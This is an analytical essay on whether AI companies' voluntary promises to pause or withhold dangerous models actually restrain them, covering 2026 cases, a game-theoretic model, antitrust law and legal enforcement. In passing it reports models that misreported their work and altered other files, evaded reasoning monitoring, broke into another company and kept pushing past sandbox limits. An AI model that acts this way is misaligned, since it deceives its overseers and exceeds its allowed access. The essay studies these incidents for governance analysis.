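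OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade than the company had planned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

It is unclear how much the delay improved safety. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model behaved similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting. This fault may be milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have decided to tolerate more of it. Scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and the new model on the same tests would settle the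 question.

The table summarises OpenAI's decisions. In every case, OpenAI itself judged the risk.

| Decision | What OpenAI held back | For how long | Did a written threshold require it? | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model | Nine months | No | Universities studied possible misuse |
| First training pause, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Not the first steps; the Critical threshold applied to later work on Astra | METR and Redwood investigated the break-in |
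| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | The release, then advanced hacking features | Several weeks; longer for the features | Yes, the Critical threshold | AISI tested the model before release |
| Second training pause, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days; internet access remains blocked | None known | METR and Redwood had reviewed its security earlier |
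| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The whole model | Permanently; a successor came out after 50 days | None known | None known |

### Did the promises cause the restraint?

A promise causes restraint only if the company would have gone ahead without it. Astra is the most likely example, since OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance and took the steps its framework called for. The framework probably also affected the timing, because without a defined level OpenAI would not have had to act or say anything on any particular day. It told the public within a day of concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level.

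But OpenAI might well have restricted Astra anyway. Its agents had just broken into another company, and it would have been reckless to release a model even better at hacking to the public without stronger safeguards. A company may also restrict a model when no threshold requires it, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview from the general public less than two months after dropping its promise to pause. This does not show that the old promise was unnecessary, however, because restricting one model is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development.

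The restraint often also served the companies' own interests. A business that uses an AI agent to update its accounts doesn't want one that changes other files and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was a poor product. The training pauses protected OpenAI from its own models and from the anger of other companies whose systems those models might break into. Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from training on its answers.

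These motives can all be present at once, and a company's public explanation will tend to stress the most flattering one. Records made before the decision would be better evidence. The promise made the difference if product managers had scheduled a release, the safety team had no other objection, and the company stopped only because the model had crossed a threshold, but not if managers had already decided to wait by the time someone checked the framework. An embedded evaluator with access to release records could look for this evidence.

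Researchers could also compare companies that have similar models but different promises, although the companies will differ in other ways. The most informative case would be a model that customers want, that behaves well in ordinary use, and that has crossed a threshold requiring safeguards the company cannot provide. The company would then have little reason to withhold it except the danger to other people and its own promise. Astra comes closest among the 2026 cases, but OpenAI concluded within weeks that its safeguards were good enough.

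### Is it a form of advertising?

Sceptics have another explanation, that a company advertises its product's power by calling it too dangerous to release. People said this about GPT-2 in 2019. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced limits on the model's hacking features, but also reported that the model had scored 100 percent on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Such a document may appeal to investors.

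Delaying a release costs revenue, which is the usual objection, but the cost is smaller than it may seem because customers can keep paying for the existing model. Suppose a company earns $100 million a day and a new model would raise that by 5 percent. A 30-day delay would cost it $150 million (30 × $5 million), not the $3 billion it earns in that time. Announcing the delay could be worth more than $150 million if it impressed a few large investors. The cost of the delay rises quickly if customers leave for another company.

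The advertising theory is plausible for Mythos Preview and for Astra's hacking features, where the danger came from how capable the model was. It fits GPT-6.1 Astra badly. The day before its annual conference for the developers it hoped would use its products, OpenAI said that its new model was more deceptive than the last one. The theory also fits the training pauses badly, because they drew attention to security failures, which were unlikely to impress customers.

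Share prices may eventually provide better evidence. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought the companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Before the market opened that day, Anthropic's shares traded below their initial offer price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The price should have risen if investors had treated the report as an advertisement. But one morning's trading proves little, since share prices move for many reasons.

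A company may enjoy the attention that comes from withholding a model and still be right about the risk. The way to find out is to let outsiders test the model, as AISI did with Astra. If AISI had found Astra's hacking abilities ordinary, the sceptics would have had a strong case.

### Dangerous systems that outsiders never hear about

All of these cases are known because a company announced them or a reporter found out. Outsiders are much less likely to learn that a company had doubts about a dangerous model it tested and released it anyway without disclosing those doubts. They also usually won't hear about a model that a company uses only internally.

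Relying on public announcements can make companies look far more careful than they are. Suppose companies build 20 dangerous models. They announce that they are withholding six, release four without comment, and use the other ten internally. A list compiled from the announcements would include only the six withheld models, suggesting that companies withhold every dangerous model. They would actually have withheld 30 percent and put half to use internally.

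*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that researchers had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones.

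Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but not from the model itself. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has also said that when a new model reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in, during an internal evaluation, it often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. Earlier models would stop and return to the user. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.

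A company also has commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself. It can use the model to speed up its own research, and sell some of the benefits through products for business, science or mathematics without giving anyone full access. Business Today's *'Stop training new models': OpenAI and Anthropic employees raise alarm* describes this as one approach under consideration. It might well be safer than a full release, but outsiders could easily think the company was withholding a model that it was in fact using every day.

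The employees who gave warnings may also not be typical of the staff. Someone frightened by what they see at work has more reason to talk to a reporter than a colleague who thinks everything is under control, so two dozen worried sources do not show what most of the staff believe. Mills's sources disagreed about whether researchers could fix the problems.

Companies could correct much of this distortion by publishing a list of every model above a set level of capability, with when it finished training, who was using it and whether they had decided to release it. They could describe the most sensitive models in general terms. Outsiders could then count the dangerous models that companies did not withhold as well as those they did. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a step in this direction because they cover some internal models, but none of the joint commitments requires such a list.

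## Can one company keep its promise while rivals do not?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, so its rivals had little time to profit from them. Some dangers could take years to fix, and a company that paused for that long would risk losing far more.

Suppose a careful company stops developing a dangerous model and a careless one carries on. Within months the careless company has built the same model. It wins the customers, attracts the researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems, and becomes the company that officials consult. The careful company can no longer study the most dangerous models, because it doesn't have one. The public faces the same danger, but the people managing it are less careful. If so, keeping the promise makes everyone less safe, especially when the most careful company is the one that keeps it.

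### Anthropic's version of the argument

Anthropic explains in its current policy why it dropped its promise to pause. If one developer paused and the others went ahead without strong safeguards, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what the company can do alone from what it thinks needs collective action. Anthropic introduced on its own, at a reasonable cost, its filters against biological and chemical weapons. But it may be unable to meet the highest security standards without help. The research organisation RAND describes a standard for stopping the most capable state hackers and considers it impossible to meet at present.

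Anthropic combines two arguments here. The first is that some safeguards are more than any one company can achieve. Even if every rival promised to adopt them, they would stay out of reach unless the companies also slowed down long enough to develop them or governments helped. The second is that, although any company can stop training at any time, one company pausing alone would do no good.

Whether one company's pause reduces the risk depends on the danger. If five companies sell a model that will help someone make a biological weapon and one withdraws its model, that person can use another. But when the danger is that a company loses control of its own model, each company adds to the total risk. If each of the five had an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing such a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in a given year would be about 9.6 percent. If one company stopped, it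 would fall to about 7.8 percent. The Hugging Face break-in was an example of the second danger, and OpenAI could make a repeat less likely by pausing, whatever its rivals did.

A pause could still backfire if it encouraged the other companies to take more risks. If the remaining four each raised their risk from 2 to 2.5 percent, the total risk would be back at 9.6 percent.

A more general objection to Anthropic's argument is that every company can make it, since each can point to a rival it considers less careful. If all five reason this way, all five carry on, and each may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. *The Voluntary Brake*, an essay on Anthropic's change of policy, grants that the company's argument is serious but warns that a promise that depends on rivals becomes negotiable just when people most need it. Competition is likely to be fiercest when several companies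 are close to a very valuable model, and that model may also be very dangerous.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay could leave companies in a close race with no obligation to slow down. Suppose two companies both had Anthropic's policy and were neck and neck. Neither would have to delay on the ground of having a clear lead, or match the other's safety, since neither would have made a strong argument that its model was safe. Both could go ahead without breaking a promise. If one made its model safe first, the other would have to follow, but the first would have to invest in safety without knowing whether the other was about to overtake it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply.

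### A game with two companies

Game theorists analyse such problems by writing down what each side gets from every combination of choices. In this example, companies A and B have each built a dangerous model and can either withhold or deploy it. The invented payoffs below show how good each outcome is for a company, counting its profits and its share of the harm from any disaster. A's payoff comes first.

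| | B withholds | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B withholds, A gets 3 by withholding too, but 4 by deploying and taking B's customers. If B deploys, A gets 0 by withholding and 1 by deploying. A therefore does better by deploying, whatever B does. B faces the same choice and also deploys, so each company gets 1 when each could have had 3 if both had withheld. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises to withhold would not solve it, because each company would still gain by breaking its promise.

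Now suppose each company promises to withhold only as long as the other does. If A secretly prepares to deploy, B detects this in time with probability q and deploys as well, so A gets only 1. If B does not detect it in time, A gets 4. A's average payoff from cheating is therefore:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q

A gets 3 by keeping its promise and 4 − 3q by cheating, so keeping the promise is at least as good as long as q is at least one third.

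| Chance of detection in time | Average payoff from cheating | Payoff from keeping the promise | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | Cheats |
| 20 percent | 3.4 | 3 | Cheats |
| One third | 3 | 3 | Is indifferent |
| 50 percent | 2.5 | 3 | Keeps its promise |
| 90 percent | 1.3 | 3 | Keeps its promise |

The required chance rises above one third as the model becomes more valuable. If a lone deployer got 10 instead of 4, cheating would bring 10 − 9q on average, and q would have to be at least 78 percent.

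The calculation also assumes that A is certain B will keep its promise. Suppose A thinks the probability of this is only p. If A keeps its own promise and B cheats, A gets 1 when it notices in time and 0 when it doesn't, or q on average. If A cheats and B does too, A gets 1. A should then keep its promise if:

3p + q(1 − p) ≥ (4 − 3q)p + (1 − p)

This simplifies to q ≥ 1/(1 + 2p). If A is certain that B will keep its promise, q still only has to be one third. If A gives B a 50 percent chance of keeping its promise, q must be at least 50 percent, and if A gives B a 10 percent chance, q must be at least 83 percent. A company that is certain its rival will cheat will withhold only if detection is perfect, so good but imperfect monitoring cannot start cooperation without some trust.

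### What the game leaves out

Real companies have more than one rival. If a company had five, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five kept it would be only 59 percent. A single rival that deployed a system it had promised to withhold might take most of the customers.

The game also leaves out false alarms. If A wrongly concludes that B is about to deploy, A will deploy, B will respond, and the arrangement will collapse although nobody cheated. If the chance of such a mistake were 5 percent each month, the chance of at least one within a year would be 46 percent. Companies would need some way to question each other before reacting.

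A more basic problem is that company A punishes company B for deploying a dangerous model by deploying another one. The threat may deter B, but if A carries it out, the public faces two dangerous models. A fine or a lost government contract would punish B without adding to the danger.

The companies may also disagree about the payoffs. If B believes its model is safe, it may prefer that both companies deploy rather than that both wait. Monitoring will not change that preference, but evidence about the danger might.

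The game also understates the chance of cooperation because of other things it leaves out. Companies release models year after year, so one that cheats risks losing its rivals' cooperation later. A company can also withhold a few features, as OpenAI did with Astra, or delay a release by a few weeks, and see what its rivals do before risking more.

### Escape clauses

A company can add an escape clause to its promise. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommended one in case cautious developers slow down while incautious ones race ahead. Under this clause, a company could keep making its models more capable if it believed that the risk from other developers' progress was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers,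 including itself.

METR said a company using the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its progress was "no longer safe". It would also have to make clear that the danger of a catastrophe was immediate, not hypothetical, and that its own systems were part of that danger.

METR's wording would require a company to admit that it was doing something dangerous. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 requires almost the opposite, since OpenAI must first satisfy itself that it is not adding meaningfully to the risk.

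METR's version gives officials a warning they could act on and makes the clause embarrassing to use. But this also gives a chief executive a strong reason to avoid using it. She may persuade herself that the risk is tolerable and the clause isn't needed, rather than tell the government that her product might cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky described similar pressure at Anthropic when staff had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. An outside reviewer could help by deciding when the company had to tell the government.

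Anthropic has less need of an escape clause now that its promises to delay already depend on what rivals do. It has kept a useful but less alarming form of the admission that a system is not safe. It says its Risk Reports will describe any gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry.

### A joint pause after a failed test

Escape clauses let a company go ahead when its rivals do. The reverse is an arrangement under which rivals stop when one company finds a danger. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, describe how this could work:

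1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same with similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models. Nobody publishes related research.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
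5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. A company can't restrict access to a model after publishing its weights, so participants would have to agree not to publish the weights of frontier models.

Alaga and Schuett offer four versions.

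| Version | Who runs the tests | Who makes developers pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, though the public can apply pressure | A developer can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | A developer may prefer to pay the penalty |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor | Developers may not trust one body with so much power |
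| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | Laws take time, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pauses, but consider the mutual auditor a good compromise between what is desirable and what is feasible. In the game, a mutual auditor raises q. Company A doesn't have to spy on company B, because the same auditor sees both companies' models and has permission to warn each about the other. Alaga and Schuett suggest making that permission a standard clause in audit contracts. The auditor would also apply the same threshold to everyone, so companies couldn't excuse themselves by choosing easier tests.

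Participants might still abuse the scheme. A developer that is behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and one that is ahead might want to hold back its competitors. Developers could also keep improving their methods during a pause and make a sudden leap when it ended. Alaga and Schuett thought in 2023 that American pauses would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully. That judgement depends on how large the American lead is, so it needs revisiting for each pause.

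#### Why antitrust law is a problem

Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to produce less, because this raises prices and harms customers. An agreement between two AI companies to delay their next models also reduces competition, since each can keep selling its old model without fear that the other will launch a better one. The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union could both apply, and Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence.

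Regulators are wary because a price-fixing cartel has the same structure as this game, with a joint reward for restraint, a temptation to cheat and a need to detect cheaters. Monitoring that keeps companies honest about safety could also keep a cartel together. The payoffs don't include customers' interests, so an outcome of 3 for each company may be good or bad for everybody else. That depends heavily on whether the model really is dangerous, and an independent auditor's finding would be better evidence of this than the companies' word.

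Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest ways to reduce the legal risk. Companies could promise to pause separately, without discussing it. They could report a failed evaluation without mentioning what they plan to do about it, or leave the reporting to an auditor or regulator. They should also avoid retaliating against developers that don't take part. However, a company that cannot discuss its rival's plans has less reason to trust that the rival will pause. Reporting through an auditor partly avoids this problem.

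### Two industries that policed themselves

Companies in other industries have tried to regulate each other after a disaster at one company damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American chemical and nuclear industries both did this, with very different results.

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Partly in response, the US industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Members had to promise to follow its principles and codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. The association could expel members that broke this promise, but in practice it relied on encouragement, and members largely assessed themselves.

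*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used official records of toxic emissions to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A member could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others, much as an AI company could deploy a dangerous system while its rival withholds one.

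The nuclear operators went further. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant and grade it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. INPO is backed by a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down.

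*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how this worked. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting it to change enough. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was to blame, and the top executives soon left. Over the following decades, unplanned emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American plants, though not all of that improvement can be credited to INPO, because the regulator was also demanding more after Three Mile Island.

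INPO could impose real sanctions, and the government could impose worse ones. Most of INPO's members were also local monopolies in the 1980s, so they rarely lost customers to competitors when they closed a reactor for repairs, and they risked little by sharing their mistakes. By contrast, an AI company that admits a fault gives its competitors useful information and may lose business to them the same week. INPO also keeps its grades confidential, which makes operators more candid but would do little to reassure a public that doesn't trust the industry.

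AI companies share the risk that an accident at one will lead to harsh regulation of all of them. After the Hugging Face break-in, many people who worked at these companies called for a joint response.

### The calls for joint pacing in 2026

In late July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduced it with 1,224 signatures. The signatories warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

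Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. An early count found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind, about 4 percent of the three workforces combined. thezvi notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter played down the danger.

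Signing the letter required little sacrifice, so it doesn't show that any company would stop. But senior people at several companies said publicly that they might want a joint promise, which may have increased p, each company's estimate of the chance that its rivals would keep one. The tools the signers requested could increase q.

Amodei went further in his September essay, where he wrote that the government would need to give companies a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports several objections:

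- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. He thought the combination would protect established companies from new competitors.
- Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver.
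- Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk.

Lehane may be right about companies talking to each other. Stanley Woodward, a Justice Department official, said that any frontier company with a concern could get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He also alluded to a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. But according to the article, that statement does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. One company may therefore be able to warn another about a dangerous flaw, but it remains legally risky for them to agree to wait until both have fixed it.

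*AI Pacing Agreements*, by lawyers at Holland & Knight, argues that such agreements raise significant problems under the Sherman Act and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that a coordinated pause may be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. An earlier Lawfare article by the same author proposed that the authorities promise not to treat cooperation on good-faith safety research as automatically illegal, and instead weigh the research's benefits against any harm to competition.

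On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit does not prove that an agreement existed, but it gives company lawyers another reason to discourage one. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether companies needed an exemption.

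### Can the Accord's signatories check on each other?

The White House Accord commits five competing developers of frontier models to external audits. The game requires rivals to be able to check whether each has kept a promise to withhold a dangerous model, but the Accord contains no such promise. The developers made that promise in Seoul, but it leaves each of them to judge its own models.

The Accord also does not require anyone to share audit results with rival companies. If Google's auditor found that a model's safeguards had failed, Google's directors would know, but OpenAI and Anthropic might not. Even if the companies exchanged results, they might not know whether a pass at one meant the same as a pass at another, because, as Business Standard points out, they have no single testing method.

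The Accord does not penalise companies that break it, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This makes the Accord more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years than like INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, although Responsible Care did not begin with compulsory outside audits.

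The signatories could improve this through the regular meetings they have agreed to hold to develop standards. They could agree on a few common tests and let each auditor tell the other signatories when a model fails one, without revealing how the model works. To limit the antitrust risk, the auditor could send the warning through the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Four of the five developers, all except Meta, already have agreements to let the center see their models before release, though these might miss a model that a company keeps for its own use.

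Developers that have not signed the Accord would remain a problem. Zhipu and Mistral made the Seoul commitments but are not parties to the Accord, and other companies have signed neither. If one of these developers came close to the frontier, the signatories could still expect to lose their customers by waiting, even if they monitored each other perfectly.

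## When does a voluntary promise become enforceable in law?

A law could bind developers that never signed the Accord. It could also hold signatories to their promises, which ordinary contract law mostly does not. In the United States, a promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and the public gives AI companies nothing for promising to be careful. Courts sometimes enforce a promise without such an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. But someone who took a job because of a company's safety policy would have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a document that the company had said it might amend.

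### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a policy statement it issued in 1983, it must show three things to prove deception:

1. The company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people.
2. It was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it.

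The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. If a company states on its website that outsiders test every model before release, but releases one that no outsider has tested, the statement is false. A promise about the future is harder to challenge. It is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, or kept advertising it after abandoning it. But a company that sincerely promised in 2023 to pause, and announced in 2026 that it no longer would, may not have deceived anyone.

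Materiality could also be a problem. The FTC generally presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. But a company could reply that customers choose a model for its price and quality, not because its developer has promised to withhold another model that might help terrorists.

The FTC has occasionally treated a company's reversal of a promise as a wrong in itself. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold a reading course for children, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. It also objected when the company rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one. Those customers had handed over their information because of the promise. Users of an AI model have usually handed over nothing comparable that a weaker safety policy would put at risk, so the precedent is more useful for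 enforcing privacy promises than promises to withhold dangerous systems.

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users by breaking its privacy promises. Facebook accepted an order that required outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for deception unless the deception violates an existing order.

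The compulsory assessments were less impressive. PwC, the accounting firm Facebook hired, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on a huge number of its users.

#### The 2026 investigations

On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, an FTC official confirmed that the commission was investigating possible unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies and harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). As of the next day, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

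Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials. The FTC would need the marketing materials for a deception case, which compares what a company said with what it did. Nothing in these reports suggests that the FTC is examining promises to withhold models.

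California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and with constant oversight, but Bonta alleges that it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

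Bonta also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the community at large. This claim doesn't depend on a promise, so if it succeeded, a company could not avoid liability by withdrawing its safety policy. It is hard to predict how courts will respond. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint they knew was harmful. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that the lower court had stretched nuisance law too far.

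### What companies tell their investors

Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, shareholders can sue if a company misled them knowingly or recklessly about something important and they lost money as a result. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can usually sue a company over an important falsehood in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public, without proving that it meant to mislead them.

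A false statement about safety can matter enough to investors for the SEC to bring a case. In January 2019 a dam belonging to the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of manipulating safety audits, obtaining fraudulent certificates that its dams were stable, and then assuring investors that it followed the strictest international practices. Vale settled for $55.9 million in 2023.

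Courts are much less receptive to claims based on vague statements. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who argued that the company's ethics code was misleading because its chief executive had violated it. The court considered the code an aspiration, not a factual claim. Courts would probably treat "We are committed to safety" the same way, but they could find a specific statement such as "An outside auditor tests each model before release" to be false.

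#### Anthropic's prospectus

In its S-1 prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure whether they were aligned. The damage from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

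Other warnings are more directly relevant to withholding. Anthropic said its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also said it might discover a model's abilities only after deployment and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify" the model at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

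These warnings protect Anthropic if it keeps its promises, because a shareholder who loses money when it withdraws a dangerous model can't easily claim to be surprised. But an investor who has read that safety measures may fall behind will also struggle to sue if Anthropic breaks those promises. This protection is limited, because a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it knows it has already happened. Facebook's shareholders made this argument about its warnings that someone might misuse personal data, and in 2023 an appeals court let that part of their case proceed.

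According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic told investors it would admit embedded evaluators but treated slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do. A separate class of share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on normal matters, which makes it easier for them to resist shareholders who want a risky model released. But the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the arrangement doesn't stop them from releasing such a model themselves.

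OpenAI confidentially submitted its own draft prospectus in June, according to *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026). A company that submits a draft confidentially must make it public at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares.

Securities law protects people from buying shares on false information, not from dangerous AI. A company that announces it will no longer wait for audits has told its investors the truth, and if its share price rises on the news, they have no loss to sue over.

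### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a company's promises more direct legal weight. It applies most strictly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they use and how they involve outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

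SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to release a model above a threshold if the company's framework says that it will withhold such models. The law doesn't set the thresholds, require an external audit or otherwise prohibit the release of a dangerous model. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company that earned an extra $5 million a day from the new model would recover that penalty in less than five hours, although losing the case might do more damage than the fine.

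#### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least twice. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required for models rated "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Schelling would have called this casuistry, though OpenAI may have been honestly explaining what it had meant.

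The September complaint was simpler. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but the Midas Project said the company had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It is much easier to check whether a company has published a document than whether its safeguards were good enough, so a prosecutor might prefer to start with a case like this.

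By early October, Bonta's office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). But when he sued in November, he used older, broader laws. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of unfair or fraudulent practices and public nuisance, and does not mention SB 53. Courts therefore still haven't ruled on how closely the new law requires companies to follow their own commitments.

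#### The cost of changing the framework

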